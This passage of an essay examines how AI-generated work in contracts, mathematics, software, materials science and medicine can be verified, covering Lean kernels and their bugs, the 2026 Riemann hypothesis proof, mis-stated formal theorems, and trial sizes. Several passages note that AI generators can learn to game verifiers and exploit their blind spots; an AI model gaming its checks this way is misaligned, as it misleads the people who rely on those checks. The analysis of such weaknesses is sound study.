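Suppose experts read a random 1,000 of the contracts that a firm's verifier accepts each month. If 2% of the accepted contracts are wrong, the sample will usually estimate that rate to within about one percentage point, whether the firm releases 10,000 contracts a month or 10 million. If each contract takes an hour to read, the experts spend one hour for every ten contracts released in the first case and one for every 10,000 in the second. Because the sample comes from accepted work, it also includes contracts that game the verifier. Updating the verifier is then a running expense that makes up a smaller share of the total cost as output grows.

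AI verifiers can't replace the sample. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting for the judge's biases can at best halve the amount of ground truth needed. Often no judge is more capable than the newest generator. But for a firm that releases 10 million contracts, needing a sample of 1,000 rather than 500 makes little difference.

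Rare disasters are harder to manage this way. If one accepted contract in 10,000 contains an error that could ruin the firm, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of including no such contract. The firm would have to read far more contracts or find a check designed for that error. Experts who share the verifier's blind spot would miss the error even if they read the contract containing it.

Slow feedback is the other obstacle. If the faults in a supply contract take four years to emerge and the firm replaces its generator twice a year, the first full set of outcomes will come from a generator that is by then eight versions old. The firm could pay for more expert opinions in the meantime, but spending more would not make the outcomes arrive sooner.

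## Machine-checked proof in mathematics and software

AI verifiers share blind spots with the models they check, and generators can learn to exploit those blind spots. A proof assistant avoids much of this trouble because it checks every step against fixed rules of logic, however plausible the work looks. The check also doesn't require waiting for later events to reveal a mistake. Mathematics is therefore where machines are most likely to remove the verification bottleneck, if they can do so anywhere.

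### How a proof assistant works

Someone who uses Lean has to supply a statement and a proof, both in Lean's formal language. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, uses an example in his talks that anyone can follow: the square of an odd number is odd. The statement needs only two lines:

```
def IsOdd (m : Nat) : Prop := ∃ j, m = 2 * j + 1
theorem odd_sq (m : Nat) : IsOdd m → IsOdd (m * m)
```

The first line defines an odd number as one more than twice some whole number j. The second states that if m is odd, then so is m × m.

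To prove this, someone has to find the whole number that shows m × m is odd. Multiplying out (2j + 1)(2j + 1) gives 4j² + 4j + 1, which equals 2(2j² + 2j) + 1, so the number is 2j² + 2j. The kernel, a small program inside Lean, checks whether each step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. If the proof mistakenly gave 2j² + j, the two sides of the equation would be 9 and 7 when j is 1, so no valid steps could prove them equal and the kernel would reject the proof.

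People and AI systems rarely write out every step of a proof. They give commands called tactics, such as one that multiplies out brackets, and Lean turns these into a complete proof. The kernel checks only the finished proof, as de Moura explains, so an AI model can make any number of mistakes on the way without producing a false theorem. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in the MIT course notes *Lecture 14*, consider this design a natural fit for AI because nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

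In the OSVerify example, where 1% of AI-written proofs were valid, experts had to read about 45 proofs to find a valid one. A kernel that rejects every invalid proof reduces that to one, but it can't accept a correct proof written in ordinary English until someone translates it into a formal language.

### Bugs in the checker

Kernels are software, so they can have bugs. In July 2026, a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the mistake to a missing check in the kernel. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after someone reported the bug.

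Lean users can recheck a proof with independent kernels, of which nanoda is the main one. But the false proof also got past a week-old version of nanoda, through an unrelated bug that had just been fixed in the current version. Another kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. Knight and Leveson's students made some of the same mistakes without copying each other, and copying makes shared mistakes even more likely.

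Since October, Lean has come with four extra kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote under close supervision, together with a proof that its rules can't lead to a contradiction. The developers also used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, in case the software that runs it has a bug. Users still have to trust the official kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche, and the consistency of standard set theory, which the proof assumes. But a false theorem now has to get past several programs, and when developers fix a bug in a kernel, it stays fixed, which developers of AI judges can't count on.

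### What formal proof used to cost

Mathematicians had trouble checking very long proofs decades before AI could write them. The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it to a finite number of cases and had a computer check them. Liu recalls the long debate that followed about whether an argument nobody can check by hand is a proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier answered the practical doubt about the proof's correctness with a formal proof in Coq, another proof assistant.

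Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. Referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on it and couldn't certify all of it, according to The Indian Express. Hales responded by organising a formal proof, which he and his colleagues finished in 2014. It took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

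Formalising a proof took so much work that hardly anyone would do it for a proof that referees could read. The mathematician Floris van Doorn told Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising even a one-page textbook proof took days or weeks when Lean already had all the concepts. Formalisation was mainly worthwhile when human checking had failed. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, asked Lean users to check a proof of his because nobody else knew the area well enough to be sure of it. They confirmed it after half a year.

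AI has made formalising proofs much faster within about a year. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura says that Buzzard laughed in April 2026 when someone asked whether AI would help. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had formalised the proof in 11 days, in 13 million lines. Claude started from a simplified version of the known proof. The comparison with Hales's 20 years is rough, because those are years of labour and the 11 days are elapsed time, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

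*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can formally verify their own papers. Buzzard, who introduces the piece, suspects he wouldn't have believed this in 2024.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, which has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof consisted of a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. He had no readable paper, and he admitted he didn't yet understand all of the mathematics.

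The next day, the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed a statement certifying the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes it as expressing "full confidence". Volunteers had compiled the code and run several kernels on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code hidden in the files couldn't interfere. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reports that the nanoda kernel took about 28 minutes and con-leche just over 3.

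The volunteers also had to confirm that the code proved the right statement. They found that it used only Lean's three standard axioms, so it didn't assume the hypothesis or anything else unproved. Its statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll had published that statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also examined whether the proof could establish other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which would probably have exposed a mistake in the definitions.

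Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the one meant to be more readable has about 300,000 lines, and the other has about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version a day later. Rewriting a conventional proof so heavily could introduce errors, and referees would have to start checking it again from the beginning. The reduction also shows that line count is a poor measure of how much mathematics a formal proof contains.

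Understanding the proof is taking much longer than verifying it. The second version of Rubinstein's explanation was 265 pages long and still left out several intermediate results. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two more accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, which relied heavily on AI and hadn't had a full human review. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards its million-dollar prize for a solution.

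This fits Cohn's argument that understanding becomes the scarce part. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), some mathematicians now deliberately use Lean to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form people can follow.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October allows a comparison between manuscripts with and without formal proofs. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from Buzzard's blog. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error in one had ruined an argument and a construction on which the other two depended. None of the three had Lean code. Liu adds that OpenAI revised fourteen others within days, and OSVerify later found mistakes in eleven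 OpenAI preprints whose main results survived.

The table compares how mathematicians confirmed four results from 2026.

| Result | Released as | How people checked it | Time after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean code | Several kernels, plus a check of the statement | One day |
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | An explicit formula | The proof assistant Isabelle | Within a day |
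| Counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | A proof in ordinary language | Nine mathematicians, and separately a Lean proof | About a month for the Lean proof |
| No zeros of the zeta function beyond 7/8 | A proof in ordinary language | Specialists reading it | Unfinished after three weeks |

The last of these is a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis from OpenAI's October release. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that the specialist Alexander Dunn believed a still weaker version was correct, but that he and others were still reviewing it in late October. The proof of the full hypothesis then established the weaker result, because if all the zeros lie on one line at 1/2, none can lie beyond 7/8. It does not show whether OpenAI's own argument for the weaker result works.

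Part of this speed comes from doing work earlier, since a result released in Lean has already been translated, while readers of an ordinary paper start from nothing. Counting that translation makes little difference for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's breakthrough came on 15 November, so even if all of the translation happened after that, the whole process took less than a week. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that expert review of a major result usually takes months or years.

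The sign error shows that people can also find a mistake in an informal paper within a day. People take far longer to confirm that a paper has no mistakes, and a kernel saves the most time on that task.

A journal that accepted only papers with Lean code would have avoided the three withdrawn papers, but it would also have rejected more than half of the release, including many papers that are probably correct. The journal could ask AI to formalise those papers too, so most of these false rejections may only be delays.

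Lean code doesn't guarantee quick confirmation either. On the day Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he and Tristan Buckmaster also posted a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with about 600,000 lines of Lean. When Liu wrote about it later that month, nobody had checked it independently, and a numerical part was still unpublished. Volunteers dropped other work to check the Riemann hypothesis proof because the problem is so famous, but few of OpenAI's papers will attract that kind of attention.

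### When the formal statement is wrong

A kernel can check that a proof fits its formal statement, but not that the statement is what people meant. Suppose someone leaves out the "+ 1" in the definition of an odd number, so that it describes even numbers instead. The theorem that the square of an odd number is odd would still be true under this definition, because the square of an even number is even. The kernel would accept a proof, and anyone who read only the theorem's name would think it was about odd numbers.

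A false statement is less dangerous because nobody can prove it. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and that Lean accepts as a statement: for all natural numbers a, b and c, and any n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove it would soon notice the mistake, but a mistake that makes a statement easier to prove would not be caught this way.

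In about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's release, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily have thought it did. Critics of OpenAI's September result on a version of the Navier–Stokes problem similarly argued that its formal proof didn't correspond to the argument in the paper, although the proof passed every checker.

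Checking a statement can take a few minutes or a great deal of work. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to read a short definition in a library that experts had already examined. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list.

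He considers Axiom's proof the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes some sense, because if the definition of one group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The claim that the list is complete would then be false, and nobody could prove it. But the reasoning fails for definitions that are too broad. If one accidentally covered every group, the theorem would be easy to prove and worthless.

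People can reduce this risk by asking for proofs of small extra theorems. Trying to prove that 3 is odd would expose the missing "+ 1", and Sutherland's work on equivalent statements served the same purpose for the Riemann hypothesis. Such tests still need someone who knows what the definition should mean.

Speed could make the problem worse, because a wrong definition in a shared library affects everything built on it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support large-scale formalisation but are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible. They think a poor attempt would probably do lasting damage.

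### Programs with proofs

Proof assistants can also check software, because a program's behaviour follows from its code by fixed rules. De Moura told Superinteressante that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so companies did it only in critical areas such as cryptography.

AI is also reducing the effort these proofs require. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI model translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The model then proved that if the Lean version compresses any data smaller than one gibibyte, at any compression level, decompressing it returns the original. The proof covers every possible input below that size, which no set of tests could do.

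The theorem doesn't require the program to make files smaller, so a program that left them unchanged would satisfy it. The AI's version also passed zlib's ordinary tests, which make such a failure very unlikely, but the proof, although complete, doesn't rule it out because the specification is partial.

Cryptography has better specifications, because the algorithms have exact mathematical definitions. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) took its specifications from existing libraries of such definitions and used AI systems to prove that production code met them. Most programs have no such library, so someone has to write the specification from scratch.

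In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), AI agents studied three codebases, wrote specifications and proved more than 1,200 theorems, with almost no human work. They found real bugs in a drone autopilot. But an agent that infers the specification from the code may write down what the program does instead of what its users need, and then prove that the program does it.

### From application code to a chip

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes the most ambitious project of this kind. Over five weeks, Hickey, working alone, directed five AI agents running on consumer Claude subscriptions. They produced a compiler, a small system for running several tasks at once, and a processor design, which he submitted to a shared manufacturing run. He reviewed none of the proofs, and no person wrote any of the code that describes the hardware.

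Lean's kernel checked some parts of this project and conventional tools checked others:

| Part of the project | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Schedule for routing data through a switch, from a theorem Hickey published in 1990 | Proof in Lean |
| How the compiler translates control constructs, which determine the order of a program's steps | Proof in Lean |
| Hardware blocks generated from Lean, holding 288 of the first design's 902 flip-flops (one-bit memory cells) | Proof in Lean, up to the generated design |
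| The other 614 flip-flops | Hardware code that agents wrote directly |
| Match between the generated blocks, the hardware code and the final circuit | Equivalence checks by an automatic solver outside Lean |

Hickey therefore doesn't call the result a proved processor, which would be an overstatement. The project assumes that the solver is right, because no general tool can yet bring hardware code into Lean. It also takes semiconductor physics for granted. There was no chip to test when he wrote the paper, and the manufacturer expected to deliver one in May 2027.

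Hickey mainly argues that when AI writes quickly but makes mistakes, formal verification stops being an economic burden and makes the work possible. The project shows that one expert could do the work, but there is little evidence about whether proof was cheaper than the alternatives. He calculated a cost ratio for verification but withdrew it the same day, after another run changed it by a factor of 52. One of his three runs fell in the range of 10 to 100 times extra cost that he had meant to rule out.

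He also reports that no incorrect proof entered the record. Using a kernel almost guarantees this, so it isn't evidence that the statements were right. His log of caught errors is more informative. In two weeks, the kernel and the agents' checks on one another caught about 255 design errors, including some in the formal statements.

Hickey still spent about 37 hours on the project in its last 4.9 days, or nearly eight hours a day, deciding what to build, which statements to prove and how to settle design questions. Before they started, agents questioned him about his aims and turned his answers into written requirements. To make statements easier to read, agents also wrote simplified versions and proved that each one followed from the original, so a reader of the simple version might underestimate what the agents had proved but couldn't overestimate it. By his account, people still have to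 say what they want and read what was proved, which is close to Liang's view of where the effort goes. Hickey has worked on formal methods for decades, and he doesn't claim that others would get the same results.

### How much work could have a formal specification?

Mathematics suits formal proof unusually well. People often state a theorem precisely long before anyone proves it, experts agree on what the statement means, and its truth doesn't depend on customers, weather or materials. Other work usually lacks at least one of these advantages, but parts of it can still have exact specifications.

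| Work | What people could specify exactly | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic code | That it computes the defined function | Whether the algorithm is secure and the hardware leaks secrets |
| Payroll program | That payslips add up to the total paid, and no employee can open another's record | Whether someone read the tax rules correctly, and whether the program is easy to use |
| Business strategy | The arithmetic in the forecast | Whether customers will behave as the forecast assumes |

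Work near the top of the table probably includes much of the software that other software depends on, such as compilers, file formats and communication protocols. Many programs in these areas share one specification, so people can write it once and reuse it. The rule that a program must never read memory it doesn't own can apply to almost any software. For a typical business application, people could specify some very important properties, but hardly everything its users want.

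Partial specifications become more worthwhile as proofs become easier to produce, but proofs can't remove faults that the specifications don't cover. Suppose a payroll program has 100 faults, and 60 of them violate requirements its owners could state exactly. Perfect, effortless proof would remove only those 60. People or AI judges would still have to look for the other 40, which might include a misread tax rule.

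Specifications of physical things also rest on assumptions that have to be tested by measurement or experiment. An engineer can prove that a bridge design satisfies the equations for its load, but only measurements can show that the steel is as strong as assumed. A chemist could prove what a model predicts about a new drug, but would still need an experiment to find out whether the drug works.

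## Discoveries that must be tested in the physical world

A new claim about the physical world has no ground truth until somebody tests it and measures what happens. An answer key contains only what people have already found out, so nobody can look up whether a new drug prevents heart attacks.

AI can now propose such claims very quickly. In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (2026), Pires, Cavignac and colleagues gave an AI agent a database of about 15 million calculations on crystals and asked it for a solar-cell material that nobody had tried. The agent chose a compound of strontium, zinc and phosphorus in 4 minutes and 20 seconds. The researchers point out that materials science has no proof assistant, and that verifying a synthesis takes a laboratory and often weeks of work. If one synthesis takes three weeks, an agent working nonstop at this rate could propose about 7,000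 materials in that time.

The feedback latency of a physical claim can include the time it takes to run the experiment, wait for the effect, and gather enough cases to tell the effect from chance. The table gives rough examples.

| Claim | Running the experiment | Waiting for the effect | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| This alloy is harder than steel | About a day | None | A few samples |
| This paint protects a bridge for 20 years | About a day | 20 years | A few dozen painted panels |
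| This drug saves one patient in 100 | Months or years of recruiting | Years | Thousands of patients |

### What a drug trial needs

Suppose 5% of people with a certain heart condition die within three years, and a new drug would lower that to 4%. To find out whether it does, researchers assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo and count the deaths. With 100 people in each group, they would expect five deaths on the placebo and four on the drug, but chance could easily produce more deaths in the drug group.

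Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gives a rule of thumb for how many people each group needs:

n = 16 × p̄(1 − p̄) / δ²

Here p̄ is the average of the two death rates and δ is the difference between them. For this drug, n is 16 × 0.045 × 0.955 / 0.01², or about 6,900 people in each group and nearly 14,000 in total. The 16 comes from the conventions that a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit if it is real, and only a 5% chance of finding a difference if the drug does nothing. Researchers who want 95% and 1% must replace the 16 with 36, which raises each group to about 15,500.

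If clinics recruit 500 patients a month, filling the trial takes more than two years. Following the last patient for three years brings the total to more than five years.

A better AI model can't change the death rate of a given group of patients or the benefit of a given drug, but it can help researchers choose a different drug or different patients, which sometimes makes an enormous difference.

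| Trial | Deaths without and with the drug | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% and 4% | 6,900 |
| A drug half as effective | 5% and 4.5% | 29,000 |
| A drug twice as effective | 5% and 3% | 1,500 |
| The original drug in patients at higher risk | 20% and 16% | 1,500 |
| The original drug in only the patients it helps | 5% and 0% | 160 |

The last row shows a hypothetical drug that prevents every death among the fifth of patients who have a particular mutation but does nothing for anyone else. The death rate across all patients would still fall from 5% to 4%. If researchers knew about the mutation beforehand, they could test about 1,600 people for it and run the trial on the 320 or so who have it. If a model suggested the wrong mutation, a trial that small would probably find no benefit.

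None of these choices speeds up a benefit that takes three years to appear. Patients are also scarce. Testing 1,000 AI-designed drugs in trials of the original size would require nearly 14 million people with the condition.

### Measuring something quicker

Doctors can sometimes avoid the wait by using a surrogate outcome, a quick measurement that replaces the slow result that matters. Like a test suite, a surrogate outcome requires most of the work up front. Researchers first run long trials to establish that the measurement predicts the slow result, and later trials can then rely on it.

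Trials of HIV drugs can measure the amount of virus in the blood as a surrogate for AIDS and death. Early trials followed patients until they developed AIDS or died, and showed that drugs that lowered the amount of virus also delayed both. In the 1990s, regulators began to accept the virus count as evidence that a drug works. A drug's effect on the count shows within weeks, and a trial can finish in about a year. The surrogate works well partly because the virus causes the disease.

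Heart-rhythm drugs seemed to offer a similar shortcut. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs suppress those beats. CAST was designed to test whether suppressing them would reduce deaths from irregular heart rhythms, as Pratt and Moye explain in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a registry entry, describes a preliminary phase in which doctors gave patients the drugs and kept only those who responded. The drugs had therefore already suppressed extra heartbeats, the surrogate measure, in everyone who entered the main trial.

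After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991). Early results showed 3.6 times as many deaths from irregular heart rhythms, the deaths doctors had hoped to prevent. Recruitment began in June 1987, and the researchers stopped both drugs in April 1989. They kept testing a third drug, moricizine, until 1991, when they stopped that too because of excess deaths.

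Detecting a difference as large as the one in CAST takes only about 380 people in each group, by Lehr's rule. The trial was quick because the harm was large. If the drugs had raised the death rate by one percentage point, CAST would probably have missed it.

An AI verifier that scored drugs on how well they suppressed extra heartbeats would have passed all three. A generator trained against that verifier could have designed many more drugs like them. AI may find better surrogates in the records of past trials, but a drug that works in a new way can have effects that a surrogate misses, so someone has to keep checking surrogates against the slower outcomes they are meant to predict.

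### Why protein structures were different

Checking a protein's predicted shape once took months or years of laboratory work. Since 1971, biologists have deposited the structures they measured in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. It held about 170,000 structures when Google DeepMind trained the version of AlphaFold that largely solved the problem of predicting them in 2020.

Researchers also had a good test ready in CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published. Entrants predict the structures, and a computer compares the predictions with the measurements. Scoring a prediction costs almost nothing because the laboratories have already done the experiments.

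Materials science has a comparable archive. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu et al., 2024) puts the main database of known inorganic crystals at about 200,000 entries. But AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins that already exist, while a materials model has to predict whether a compound will form at all. An archive of successful syntheses provides little evidence about that because it leaves out the failures.

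Even a perfect answer key can only be used to check answers to the question it covers. For example, a protein's shape can help chemists design a drug that binds to it, but they can't tell from the shape whether patients who take the drug will live longer.

### The A-Lab dispute

In November 2023, researchers in Berkeley, California, announced that their automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured the products by X-ray diffraction, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on the arrangement of a crystal's atoms. Software classified each synthesis as a success or failure by comparing its pattern with the one the target should produce.

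Leeman and colleagues, chemists in Princeton and London, examined the A-Lab's results and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. In about two thirds of the claimed successes, they thought the robots had probably made a known compound. The predicted material might have two metals in separate, fixed positions, while in the known compound the same metals share those positions at random. If the metals have similar numbers of electrons, the two arrangements may be impossible to distinguish with X-rays. They wanted anyone who claims a new material to show that known ones don't fit the X-ray pattern equally well.

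Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues at the A-Lab replied in *Nature* with an *Author Correction*. They report that they reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes, with the other four inconclusive. They also explain that "new" had meant new to their prediction software, not necessarily new to science.

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as making a target material. The correction accepts a partly disordered version of the target, and the critics don't. But the corrected paper no longer claims that all the materials were new to science, so the critics' main objection stands. The robots finished in 17 days, and it took more than two years to settle what they had made. Most of that delay came from interpreting measurements, and better software could shorten that work.

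In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) applied the stricter standard to 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together and examined the products. Only three formed a previously unreported compound with a predicted structure. A fourth formed a new structure, though not the predicted one. Ten formed disordered versions, and eleven separated into mixtures.

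The researchers tried to exclude known compounds before they started, but a later, more thorough literature search found earlier reports of three of the products. An AI agent could do that part of the checking without a laboratory.

### What automated laboratories do in 2026

The A-Lab now completes rounds of experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*). When a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it remotely. People still verify and interpret the results.

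Other laboratories work at similar speeds. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes one that ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanomaterials brighter, using each result to adjust the next recipe. AZoM's *AI Enters the Quantum Materials Lab and Builds a Graphene Transistor* reports that a system called Qumus built a working transistor from sheets one atom thick without human intervention.

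These laboratories can still fall behind the systems that propose experiments. A Swedish laboratory's software generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast, based on 16 amino acids. The researchers chose to test hypotheses about five of those amino acids, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*. The company Radical AI can make and analyse more than 25 alloys a day, according to Rock-Torcivia's *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (2026). If other compounds were as quick to make, one such laboratory working at 25 a day would take about 11 years to try the roughly 100,000 that one database lists as stable.

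Eleven laboratories could do it in a year, so this delay depends mostly on money and engineering. Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University has proposed linking laboratories so that they learn from one another's results and repeat fewer experiments.

The number of experiments can be a misleading measure of progress. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) want laboratories to report the numbers of experiments, valid measurements and confirmed claims separately. A laboratory might run 1,000 experiments, get valid measurements from 900 and have two claims confirmed by an independent test. Running experiments twice as fast would help little if the extra samples were contaminated.

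### Choosing better experiments

A laboratory also makes more progress if it runs fewer experiments that were bound to fail. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent chose which samples to measure in a replay of old data on making a dye. It reached the best reaction conditions at about its seventh measurement, compared with 14.5 on average for a random order. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), which used real dyes and a robot, a language model seemed to match target colours in fewer rounds than a standard statistical method.

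*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) is a harder test, with six tasks based on published experiments. An agent had to find enough good designs using few measurements, then deliver a model that could rank unmeasured designs. In one task, 58 of 677 biosensors were good enough to count, and the agent could measure only 30. It had to find 21 of the 58 to pass, while choosing at random would find two or three.

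GPT-6 Astra passed 72% of its attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67%, but the ten systems together passed only 51 of 180 attempts. Even in the failed attempts, agents were finding good designs at 2 to 7.6 times the random rate by the second round. The models may have seen some of the published results in training, so they could do worse on new problems.

An existing model could also have helped Di Gianluca and colleagues choose which compounds to test. The model predicts from a compound's ingredients how likely its atoms are to be disordered. For at least 14 of the 34 compounds they tested, it put that chance above one half, and none of those formed the predicted structure. Skipping them would have saved at least 14 syntheses without losing any of the new compounds. Choosing better candidates raises the base rate, which makes each experiment more worthwhile.

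AI has so far helped with some steps more than others. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) compares recipes for making materials from humans and language models. The language models' recipes worked 71% to 75% of the time for known materials and 14% to 22% for new ones. Human recipes did about as well, at 79% to 83% for known materials and 17% to 22% for new ones. Both kinds of recipe relied on experience that was much less useful for new materials.

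### Simulation and the speed limit

Accurate enough simulations could replace some experiments, but simulations of crystals aren't that accurate yet. Pires and colleagues note that standard calculations of a compound's energy have typical errors about as large as the margin by which most compounds are stable. These calculations can rule out clearly unstable candidates, but they often can't determine whether a borderline compound is stable.

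In medicine, a simulation might replace the placebo group. If it exactly predicted the death rate without the drug, researchers could give everyone the drug and compare the deaths with the prediction. Lehr's rule then uses 8 instead of 16, and the trial has only one group, so the heart trial would need about 3,400 people instead of nearly 14,000. But if the simulation predicted 5% and the true rate were 4%, a useless drug would appear to save one patient in 100.

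Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Arvind Narayanan debated a broader version of this question in Asterisk in April 2025. Narayanan argued that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop, because AI systems have to learn from failures in real organisations, which takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects while the systems still have faults.

Cotra replied that skills learned from games, code and simulations might transfer. She suggested that after 10 million practice runs on video games, a model might need only 10,000 real examples to learn a job instead of 10 million. Narayanan accepted that strong transfer or convincing simulations would count heavily against his view. He said the most persuasive evidence would be a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, developed almost entirely in a lab.

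They were discussing how AI learns skills, which is different from discovering a new fact. Even if Cotra is completely right about transfer, a model with excellent medical knowledge might still be unable to determine whether a particular new drug damages the liver after two years. It could make a better guess, and sometimes existing knowledge would settle the question. Otherwise, somebody has to give people the drug and wait for the results.

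### When understanding makes trials smaller

If researchers know exactly what causes a disease, they can aim for effects so large that a trial needs only a few patients to detect them. Suppose a disease kills 90% of patients within a year and a treatment cuts that to 30%. By Lehr's rule, a trial would need about 11 people in each group.

In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy designed to correct his mutation, which had left his liver unable to clear ammonia from his blood. Afterwards, he could eat more protein and needed less medicine. A large trial was impossible because the therapy was made for one person. Later that year, leaders of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a way to approve such treatments on evidence from a few patients, provided the biological mechanism is well understood.

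AI may uncover many more mechanisms, and this seems to be the optimists' best hope for medicine. But the heart-rhythm drugs also had a plausible mechanism. In the baby's case, doctors knew the exact fault and could compare him with the usual course of a severe disease. Many common illnesses have several causes and vary greatly between patients, so a drug that corrects one cause may make only a small difference.

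### Which delays could disappear

The time it takes to run experiments looks like the easiest delay to remove. Robots can work at night, companies can build more laboratories, and better models can help researchers skip experiments that would have failed. For a claim about an alloy's hardness, these changes remove nearly all of the delay.

Researchers can also study fewer patients, but only if they find larger effects or patients who are more likely to show them. Sometimes they can do neither. For example, if a drug causes a fatal reaction in one person in 10,000 and nobody knows why, about 30,000 people have to take it for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such reaction.

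Waiting is the hardest delay to remove because some claims are about what happens after a set period. In the heart trial, unlimited clinics and perfect knowledge of which patients to recruit could cut the total time from over five years to just over three, but observing three-year survival would still take three years. People can act sooner on a surrogate outcome or a prediction, and often that will be sensible, but the evidence is weaker.

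Trials that take years can still produce results at a steady rate. A company that starts ten three-year trials every year will get ten results every year once the first ones finish. The delay matters more when each result has to guide the next experiment, because twelve years leave room for only four rounds of three-year trials, however many drugs the company tests in each round.

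## What happened when earlier checking was automated

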